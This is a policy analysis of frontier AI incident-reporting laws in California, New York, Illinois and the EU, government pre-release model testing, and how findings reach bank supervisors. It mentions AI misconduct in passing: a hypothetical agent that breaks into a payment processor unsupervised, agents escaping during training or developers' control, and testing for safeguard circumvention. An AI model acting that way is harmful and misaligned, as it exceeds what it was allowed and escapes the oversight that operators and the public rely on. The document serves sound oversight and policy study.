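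According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in 2025 that the state adopt California's 15-day reporting deadline and require labs to report only incidents that had definitely happened. Legislators secured a 72-hour deadline and a broader range of reportable incidents, but agreed to bring most of the rest of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closer to California's wording. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

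The 72 hours start when a lab determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't postpone its report until an investigation is complete. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a close restatement of the act, lists the same four report items and 24-hour rule for danger to life as California's law. New York's new office says on its website that the 24-hour notice does not replace the 72-hour report (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026).

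That office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the New York State Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the reporting duties begin.

They also differ on who must report. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists incident reporting as a duty of frontier developers generally. The Paypers, a payments news site, describes the act as applying to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which is true of registration and the regular risk summaries. The act can also cover a lab based elsewhere if its model operates in New York. Its maximum fines are higher than California's, at $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one.

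New York also requires summaries of risk from internal use, which current guidance makes due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. A lab that finished a worrying assessment on 2 January could wait until 30 April to report it. If other developers are six months from the same capability, most of the warning time would be gone by then. The lab and DIGIT can agree on another schedule, so DIGIT could ask for earlier notice of serious results.

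Illinois's law, SB 315, requires labs to report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the deadline as 72 hours after the lab learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

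The report contains the same four items as the other two states' reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers also send the agency regular summaries of internal risk, as described in Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

Accounts differ on who must receive the 24-hour notice that Illinois requires in an emergency. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* suggests that it goes to the agency and the Attorney General. Skadden writes that it goes to a law enforcement or public safety authority, as in California and New York. A lab in such an emergency should tell all of them.

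### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that level. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them was scheduled to begin a year later.

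Developers of these models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The definition of a serious incident has no billion-dollar threshold, and an incident can qualify if it leads to a single death, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

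The Act requires these reports only "without undue delay". The deadlines in days come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which labs can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Under the Code, the theft of a model's weights is a cybersecurity breach even if no one is hurt. After the first report, the lab sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

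These reports should be far more informative than the American ones, because the lab has to describe what it knows about the chain of events, the harm, the victims, the model's role and the root cause.

Signatories also send the AI Office a model report when they release a model with systemic risk, although the Code allows a short delay in some cases. The report covers the risks, the test results, the safeguards and the lab's reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable. This gives the AI Office something close to a full risk assessment, while the American states mostly have to rely on what the lab publishes. Labs that decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, still have to comply with the Act, but the Code's deadlines and report formats don't bind them.

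The AI Office has more power to act on a report than its American counterparts. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and require the lab to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the lab up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |
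| First recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Information before an incident | Summaries of internal risk, usually quarterly | Summaries of internal risk, usually quarterly | Regular summaries of internal risk | Model report at release, under the Code |

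### Where the first office can send a report

In California, the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may, but need not, pass an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the lab's cybersecurity and national security. The law sets no deadline for passing on a report.

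That power covers incident reports and reports from employees, but the statute does not mention the summaries of internal risk. Those summaries therefore seem to stay inside the Office, which must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. This is strange, because the summaries could give the federal government early warning of a disaster, whereas it will probably have heard about one that has already happened before California forwards a report.

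New York's act is better on this point. According to IRMI, DIGIT may choose to send both incident reports and internal-risk summaries to "other governmental entities" after considering factors such as the incident's severity, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate.

A bank supervisor could receive a report through these powers, but only if an official decides to send it. California could send one to its financial regulator or to the US Treasury. In New York, labs send the report to the department that includes the state's bank examiners, but the act does not require DIGIT to share it with them. An EU report could reach a financial supervisor if that supervisor is the relevant national authority, because the AI Act gives financial supervisors a role in overseeing high-risk AI used by the firms they regulate.

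Private firms are worse off, because the California and New York laws let offices forward reports only to government bodies. An office might still issue a general warning in its own words, but neither law sets up a channel for warning a bank or a power utility.

The states also need a way to share these reports with one another. A lab may have to send similar reports to three states, while the many states without such a law receive nothing directly. Narayan proposes that New York share confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, without waiting for new legislation. New York's power to share with "other governmental entities" seems broad enough to include agencies in other states. Using the existing platform could spare the states from building their own.

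California may send New York less in return. Its list refers to the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", and it is doubtful whether that phrase includes a New York agency. The recipient's own public-records law might also force it to publish what New York had kept confidential. Even if the platform worked perfectly, the incident reports shared on it would contain little more than the four required items. The platform could still be valuable for sharing the internal-risk summaries, which regulators receive before there is an incident to report.

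### An incident on 1 March 2027

Suppose that at noon, New York time, on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers at a large lab learn that one of its agents has broken into a payment processor without human supervision. The processor serves New York, California and the EU, and card payments are failing in all three. The lab has signed the Code of Practice. The table shows the latest dates for reporting if the engineers know enough at noon for every time limit to start then.

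| Deadline | Report due | What the lab may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, noon | Notice to police or a public safety agency, if lives are in imminent danger | Whether hospitals or pharmacies depend on the processor |
| Wednesday 3 March | First EU report, if the disruption of critical infrastructure is serious and irreversible | Whether the processor can restore its records |
| Thursday 4 March, noon | New York and Illinois incident reports | How the agent got in and how much damage it did |
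| Saturday 6 March | First EU report, if this is a serious cybersecurity breach | Whether the agent entered other firms |
| Tuesday 16 March | California incident report, and the first EU report if the only ground is serious harm to property | The full losses, and perhaps the root cause |
| Wednesday 31 March | EU update, if the first report went in on 3 March | Whether the lab's fix works |
| Friday 30 April | New York summary of any assessment of internal risk from the first quarter | Whether similar models would do the same |

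The lab may have to send Illinois a report even though the processor has no customers there. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a duty to report any critical safety incident relating to a lab's models, with no condition on the victim's location.

But it is quite possible that none of the American deadlines applies. If nobody is injured and the agent did not deceive the lab, the incident counts in California only if it caused more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. A payment that arrives two days late may not count as a loss, so the processor could delay tens of billions of dollars in payments without the incident meeting the definition. The fall in the processor's share price doesn't count, because SB 53 and New York's act both exclude losses in the value of equity.

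The reporting periods may also start late. If the processor estimates only on Monday 8 March that property losses will exceed $1 billion, the lab could argue that it had no grounds to report earlier. It would then have until Thursday 11 March to report to New York and Illinois, and until Tuesday 23 March to report to California, more than three weeks after the payments failed. The lab would be unwise to rely on this argument, since a court might decide that the lab had enough information a week earlier.

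The engineers' knowledge will have even more gaps if a customer had modified the model. Hochul wrote in her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), that a report about a model modified by an unaffiliated company may describe the limits of what the developer knows. The customer would presumably have the missing records, but the memo does not require the customer to supply them.

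A bank supervisor will probably learn of the outage before any of these reports arrive, because financial firms generally have their own duties to report serious disruptions. But only the lab can tell the supervisor that an AI agent was responsible and that the lab is running other copies of it, and none of the laws in the table requires the lab to do so. They don't require the lab to tell the processor either, even while the processor is trying to work out how the intruder got in.

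### Short deadlines and broad definitions

The main argument for a 72-hour deadline is that it gives others time to act on the report. An agent that has broken into one payment processor might also be inside a second, and a report 15 days later does little to help the second. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsor presents both the shorter deadline and the duty to report a reasonable belief as protections that California lacks.

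Labs reasonably object that staff who are trying to stop an attack have to spend time with lawyers, and that what they write in the first three days may be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's complaint about deadlines that assume a known root cause is weaker here, because New York does not require labs to report the cause. A lab can file a few sentences within 72 hours and amend them later, which seems a small burden for an early warning.

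The EU's Code handles the same problem by asking for a first report within days and a full explanation much later. This is probably the best arrangement, provided that officials treat the first report as provisional. If a regulator punished honest mistakes in a three-day report, labs would soon include as little as possible in those reports.

The argument over definitions matters more. The Forum's worry about false alarms is a fair argument against a very broad definition, but California's is so narrow that its officials may receive almost no reports. Shortening the deadline for reporting a billion-dollar disaster from 15 days to three also achieves little, since officials will already know about it from the news.

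A better trigger would include some near misses. For example, the law could require labs to report any case in which their model broke into an outside organisation's systems without permission, whatever the damage. Such break-ins are fairly easy to recognise, and engineers would not have to estimate financial losses during an emergency. The rule would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not dangerous capabilities that nobody has used, which need something more like the EU's model reports.

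Officials can fix some of this without a new law. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice, argues that the design choices California makes now will shape how it manages AI risks for years. These include which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how to triage incident information. The report also concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which is hard with a four-item form.

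The Carnegie report treats SB 53 mainly as a way of producing evidence for later policy. On that view, a short, late report from a lab might still be worth having, because officials could compare it with others and improve the rules. Such a report is much less useful to a bank that needs to disconnect a system immediately. The Carnegie report discloses that some of its contributors now work for organisations with a stake in the outcome, including California's Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI.

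### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could replace much of this. On 16 October 2026 Reuters, citing Politico, reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. According to Baker Botts, the bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. The draft is based on an earlier Anthropic framework, which would apply to a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget $1 billion.

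The draft also has a reporting trigger that the state laws lack. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each lab and its models. If they concluded that a model posed an "imminent enumerated risk", they would have to tell the Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The government would hear about some dangers before they caused harm, and from someone other than the lab. The lab could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Even so, an evaluator that wants to be hired again may be reluctant to report a risk.

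The government could block a model only if a disaster were foreseeable and imminent. The draft uses the same figures as California's definition of a catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that escape their developers' control. The Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. A bank supervisor that wanted banks to stop using a dangerous model might have to find out whether its order counted as a suspension.

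Anthropic's draft is one of several competing proposals, according to Baker Botts. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a much stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over materials on request, potentially including the model's weights. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The government would receive far more information than under Anthropic's draft, which would also give thieves far more to steal.

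Anthropic's critics see its role as regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made this accusation in October 2025 and claimed that Anthropic's support for state regulation was hurting start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported exempting smaller firms. This answers the claim about start-ups well, and it applies to the new proposal too, because few start-ups earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion on research.

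It does not address another worry, that the largest labs could use a mild federal law to get rid of stricter state ones. Baker Botts notes that the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. New York could lose its 72-hour reports and the possibility of sharing them with other states. But the draft goes further than California's and New York's laws in one respect, since those laws give no office the power to stop a model. The text is still private, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether it defines a major incident more broadly than California does.

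California and New York can already let labs follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own. New York would still require the lab to send DIGIT a copy of each report when it sends the report to the federal authorities. California's statute has no such requirement, so the state's emergency office could stop receiving incident reports unless the federal government passed them on.

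## Voluntary model testing and early access by governments

The American state laws mostly require labs to report a danger after something has gone wrong. A government can learn of a danger earlier by doing its own tests on a model before release. The European Commission can insist on evaluating a model, but the US and British governments mostly depend on labs to give them access.

### How testing differs from reading a lab's report

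Government testers can run different tests from the ones a lab chose for its own report. They might test whether a model can take over a replica of a power company's network, or give the model a program with a flaw that only an intelligence agency knows about. They can also run the same test on several labs' models, which makes the results much easier to compare than the labs' own reports.

A test's quality depends heavily on what the lab provides. Ideally, testers get the same helpful-only variant of the model and software tools as the lab's own staff, plenty of computing time and some help from the lab's engineers. Even then, failing to find a dangerous ability is weaker evidence than finding one, because another week of work might have uncovered it.

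Testing can show governments what a model is capable of and where its safeguards are weak. They still need the lab's reports to learn about incidents, such as a customer using last year's model to rob a bank or an agent escaping during training.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), better known as Executive Order 14409, created a formal route for testing models' cyber abilities. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set it up, in consultation with White House officials and the Commerce Department. The process has four steps:

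1. A lab asks the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test and threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
3. If the model qualifies, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
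4. The lab and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before a model's release to the partners, who may have it for weeks before the public does. News reports often misdescribe the period as the 30 days before public release. Suppose the NSA designates a model on 1 March, the partners get it on 31 March and the public gets it on 30 April. A bank supervisor that heard about the designation on the first day would have two months to prepare, but the order does not require anyone to tell the supervisor. It mentions sharing assessments only with AI developers and researchers, "as appropriate". The Treasury is the most likely source of a warning to banks because it helps run the process.

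To protect labs' secrets, the order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. If nondisclosure covers the test results as well as the model, the NSA may need the lab's permission before it warns a hospital or a bank about what it found. The order leaves it to the framework to settle whether the results are covered. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a lab whose model leaked would need a contract or some other law to sue under.

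Another clause bars reading Section 3 as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what officials can do under that section. A later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, one of which became important ten days later.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the May draft of the order gave the government 90 days instead of 30. Trump put off a signing planned for 21 May because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a legal analysis, describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials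 opposed to regulation. In the example above, the longer period would have given the supervisor four months instead of two. But labs release new models every few months, so fewer of them might have volunteered if they had to wait 90 days.

### The framework and the models reviewed so far

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed only that the framework was final and that a meeting with industry would follow.

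The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain because its testing institute depends on early access to American models.

There is no official public list of the labs taking part. The NSA's deputy director did not name them in late August, but the headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, indicates how much access the agency wants. The best-documented participant is OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated as having critical cyber capability. "But we of course did it," he said of the voluntary review, in remarks to Axios that NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* relays, and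 he called the process productive. His remarks do not establish whether the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model, because OpenAI's rating is separate from the government's.

In two cases, officials controlled releases before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both offline. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", and that on the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. By 8 July the administration had reportedly cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

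The table separates what the public knows about the programme from what the government has kept back.

| | Public | Classified or unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber test | Its purpose and the agencies responsible | The tasks and scoring, which are classified |
| Threshold | The NSA director decides which models pass it | The level, which comes from the classified process |
| Framework | The outline in the order | The full text |
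| Labs taking part | OpenAI, by its own account | The full list |
| Trusted partners | The government helps to choose them | The selection criteria |

The order calls for a classified test but not a classified framework, so the White House could publish the procedure, the confidentiality terms and the rules for choosing partners without helping anyone cheat on the test.

### The American and British testing institutes

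The Commerce Department already had a voluntary testing programme, run by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading labs have followed, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. CAISI says it had carried out more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

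The 2024 agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. In return, it gives the labs feedback on how to make the models safer, though it can't order them to act on it. OpenAI said in 2025, for example, that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its users, and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

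CAISI publishes some of its results. In late 2024 it and the British institute released joint reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model that they had tested before launch. CAISI has also published tests of models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI could test them without an agreement, but only after their release. The published reports don't show how many of the other evaluations found something serious.

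Cyber agencies can learn of CAISI's work through a taskforce on national security testing that it set up in November 2024. The first members included the NSA, CISA, the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health, but not the Treasury or any bank supervisor. A finding about a model's ability to attack payment systems could therefore reach an intelligence agency well before it reached anyone who oversees payments.

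The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, calls CAISI a "bit player" and its British counterpart "far larger and more powerful". The institute's power comes from having money and specialists whose work the labs find useful, as it has no legal authority to compel a lab to hand over a model. OpenAI, for example, has given the institute helpful-only models and unreleased safeguards so that its staff could look for ways around the safeguards.

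The British institute tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and looks for signs that they could escape human control. It tells the lab what it found so that the lab can fix problems. In 2024 it said it would publish selected results, leave out commercially sensitive and national security material, and keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which gives cyber findings a fairly direct route to people who can warn companies. The institute has no statutory duty to brief bank supervisors.

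| | Executive Order 14409 | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of tests | Cyber abilities | Mainly national security risks, including cyber and biology | Cyber, chemical and biological risks, loss of control and safeguards |
| Access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before and after release, by agreement | Before and after release, by agreement |
| Returned to the lab | Assessments, "as appropriate" | Results and suggested improvements | Results and suggested improvements |
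| Publication | None required | Selected results | Selected results |
| Nearest recipients | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Agencies in its taskforce | National Cyber Security Centre |

In all three arrangements, the lab gets something in return, and cyber officials are in a position to learn of an important result. None of them gives critical firms a right to be warned. Labs might hesitate to take part if every result went straight to their customers, but a warning that omits the lab's name and methods should worry them much less.

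### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump. It calls for each company to monitor its models' capabilities, assign checks to an internal team, submit to an external auditor and have a board committee oversee the work. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary hostile to the labs, notes that the document is 308 words long, names no auditors and has no enforcement mechanism.

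The accord could produce more findings, since an auditor may notice things that a lab's staff have missed or chosen to ignore. But none of the four measures requires a company to pass a finding to the government, a bank or another lab. In that respect the accord is weaker than the 2023 White House commitments, which did include such sharing. Sanger thinks it goes further in another respect, because the companies agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. Those experts would still depend on someone with legal powers to act on what they disclosed.

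The original text had no deadlines, but the companies and the administration agreed on some later in the year. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a process for preventing its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then.

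The same meeting provided an example of a finding reaching the public through government. AI companies had recently made discoveries that bear on cryptography, which protects bank transfers and most other internet traffic. Officials and the companies repeated the government's assessment that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This helps a bank decide whether to replace its encryption this month, but it is much less useful for planning the next three years, because it doesn't rule out a later threat and the bank can't check a one-sentence assessment.

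### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China plan to warn each other about AI incidents, according to the White House's account of an agreement that followed a September summit in Washington (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House also expected another high-level exchange on advanced AI by November (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). The commitment may be fairly loose. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

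In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel between the United States and China as still being established. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said it would let either country promptly warn the other of a serious incident, and he expected them to exchange good practice in testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither the channel's staffing nor the response to an alert was public.

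Xi Jinping called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks when he and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His call is encouraging, but it is not an announcement that the channel is open. The two governments were also arguing over American limits on advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

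Even a working channel between governments would carry only what each government already knew. Suppose an American lab's AI agent broke into a Chinese bank. The lab would first have to tell the US government, which no general federal reporting law yet requires, or tell a state that then chose to forward the report. The US government would have to decide that the incident was serious enough for an alert, and the Chinese government would then have to tell the bank. The lab could probably warn the bank faster by contacting it directly.

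The channel is also for incidents, so a dangerous capability that nobody has used may not qualify. Either government would be reluctant to share such a finding anyway, because its rival would then know what to look for in its own models. The channel is probably most useful for preventing misunderstandings. If an escaped agent attacked a power grid, a quick message might persuade the other side that nobody had ordered the attack.

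### Whether access should stay voluntary

Voluntary access can start quickly. The administration finished its framework two months after the order was signed, whereas Altman complains that Congress has not produced a basic law since he testified in 2023. Voluntary access may also draw better cooperation, because a lab that wants help finding weaknesses has good reason to share a helpful-only model and lend its engineers. Under threat of a penalty, a lab may provide only the legal minimum. The James Madison Institute argues that voluntary testing gives the government what it needs without letting officials hold models hostage for political concessions.

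Voluntary testing is weak because a lab can refuse, submit a model late, or give testers a version that performs worse than the one it uses internally. The more a lab has to hide, the less reason it has to volunteer. Defenders of the system can reply that the leading American labs have cooperated, and that refusing would look terrible if the model later caused harm. This is a reasonable answer for OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell to the government and to large companies, but a poor one for a Chinese developer or a small lab that expects its model to attract little attention.

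There is also some doubt about how voluntary the system is. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls on Anthropic's models showed every lab what might happen if it declined a request. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks later, but said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default". Conner wrote both this critique and the piece that raised the open questions about the framework, so the two should not count as independent support for the argument.

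The June events are strong evidence that the government has leverage over labs, but weaker evidence that the framework itself is a licensing scheme, because the framework did not yet exist and export controls rest on separate legal powers. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its better argument is the procedural one that no published standard specified what Anthropic had to fix or what OpenAI had to show before a full launch. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, told Politico that the approvals were "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

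This uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone who wants labs to share findings. Anthropic told officials and the public in April that Mythos was unusually good at finding software flaws. David Sacks, one of Trump's technology advisers, later complained that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". By then the government had taken two of the company's newer models off the market. The disclosure may not have caused the ban, and there is no public evidence that another lab has since withheld a result. But a lab's lawyers could easily conclude that disclosing such findings puts its products at risk.

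The critique recommends that Congress write clear rules letting the president temporarily restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Labs would know what to expect and could challenge a bad decision. But the law would take time to pass, and it might face a constitutional challenge if courts treated models or their outputs as protected speech. In that case, the government would probably need clear standards, quick decisions and a good reason for each refusal.

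Congress could also require the largest labs to let a government institute test their models before release, while leaving them free to launch on schedule whatever the result. Labs could not withhold a model from testing, and they would have less to fear from a bad result than they do under an unwritten approval system. The requirement would not stop a lab from releasing a dangerous model. The government would need a separate emergency power to do that, and labs would worry about test results being used to justify it. Even so, a guaranteed warning would be a considerable improvement for the institutions that have to prepare.

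### A cyber test run by an intelligence agency

The NSA's test covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model, so the 30-day access would not apply to it. One reply is that the order deals with the danger that prompted it, and CAISI and the British institute test for other dangers. This is fair as long as those institutes keep their staff and their access to models. If labs come to see the NSA's review as the most important one, they may put less effort into the other tests.

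Choosing the NSA is harder to defend as a way to warn civilians. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that many security staff at critical firms won't learn the results, and that the order doesn't even require an unclassified summary for Congress. The NSA may also have an interest in leaving flaws unfixed, and it is more secretive by habit than an agency whose main job is to issue warnings.

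There are still good reasons to involve the NSA. It knows more about advanced cyberattacks than almost any civilian agency, and it can test models against techniques that no outside tester has seen. Even Hickok acknowledges that a classified test keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. CISA and the Treasury helped design the process, so the NSA does not have to issue the warning itself.

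The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) instead criticises the fact that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models before the agencies make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they depend on the government for money rather than on AI labs. Several also work closely with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably catch technical errors, but they might be slower to object if the department wanted to keep a result quiet.

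The same proposal would have the Commerce Department's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does. A regional payment processor could then see whether it qualified and argue its case if officials left it out.

Neither change would get a warning to the firms that don't qualify. For them, the simplest improvement would be a short unclassified notice whenever the NSA designates a model. It could include roughly what the model can do, which kinds of system are most exposed and when the lab expects to release it. A bank could then patch its systems sooner without learning anything about the classified test. The lab might object to revealing its launch date, so the notice could just say "within two months".

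## Briefing finance ministries, central banks and bank supervisors

Early notice of a dangerous model would be useful to bank supervisors because they can make hundreds of firms prepare for it. They got very uneven notice of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. American officials had apparently heard about it before its release, while some European regulators complained that they knew too little to judge the threat.

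### Why financial authorities want these findings

Banks use much of the same software and many of the same suppliers, so one flaw can expose many of them at once. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, found that about a fifth of their cyber incidents between the start of 2025 and September 2026 began at an outside supplier, according to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). Deliberate attacks made up a relatively small share of the major incidents, and most did little damage, so the authorities are preparing for harm that has mostly not happened yet.

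If attackers used a flaw in shared login software to shut down six banks in one morning, customers of a seventh bank wouldn't know whether theirs was next. If enough of them withdrew their money, the seventh bank could run short of cash without being attacked. Regulators already make banks hold some capital to cover losses from cyberattacks and other operational failures, but capital can't restart a payment system. The ECB's suggestions for preparing include telling customers to hold "sufficient cash" in case an attack affects their bank.

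A lab knows what its model can do and a bank knows its own systems, but neither knows how many other banks depend on the same product. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), specialists from banks, technology firms and elsewhere discussed this problem. They thought an outage at a shared provider could spread within minutes, whereas similar errors at many firms might build up slowly and be noticed only when somebody compared the firms. A supervisor is well placed to make that comparison.

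A lab can only advise a bank to fix a problem, while a supervisor can demand a plan, send in inspectors and come back to check. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of three federal bank supervisors in the United States, oversees 961 banks, of which 695 have less than $1 billion in assets. It can also examine some of the services that banks buy from outside firms (OCC, 2026). Examining one supplier that many small banks share may help them more than warning each bank separately.

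### The April meeting in Washington and the British response

On 7 April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of some of the largest American banks to the Treasury and warned them about Mythos. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed on Fox News that Bessent and Powell had discussed the cyber risks with the bankers.

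Most other details come from unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) cites them as saying that the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were among those summoned, and that JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. Some of these sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the whole financial system. That signal was useful because the administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, and bankers might otherwise have mistaken the warning for part of that dispute.

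The published accounts are less clear about how much the officials knew. Anthropic said publicly that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with the US government. An unnamed source told Reuters that the company had also briefed senior officials and important firms before the release. The accounts don't show whether the bankers heard anything that Anthropic had not already announced.

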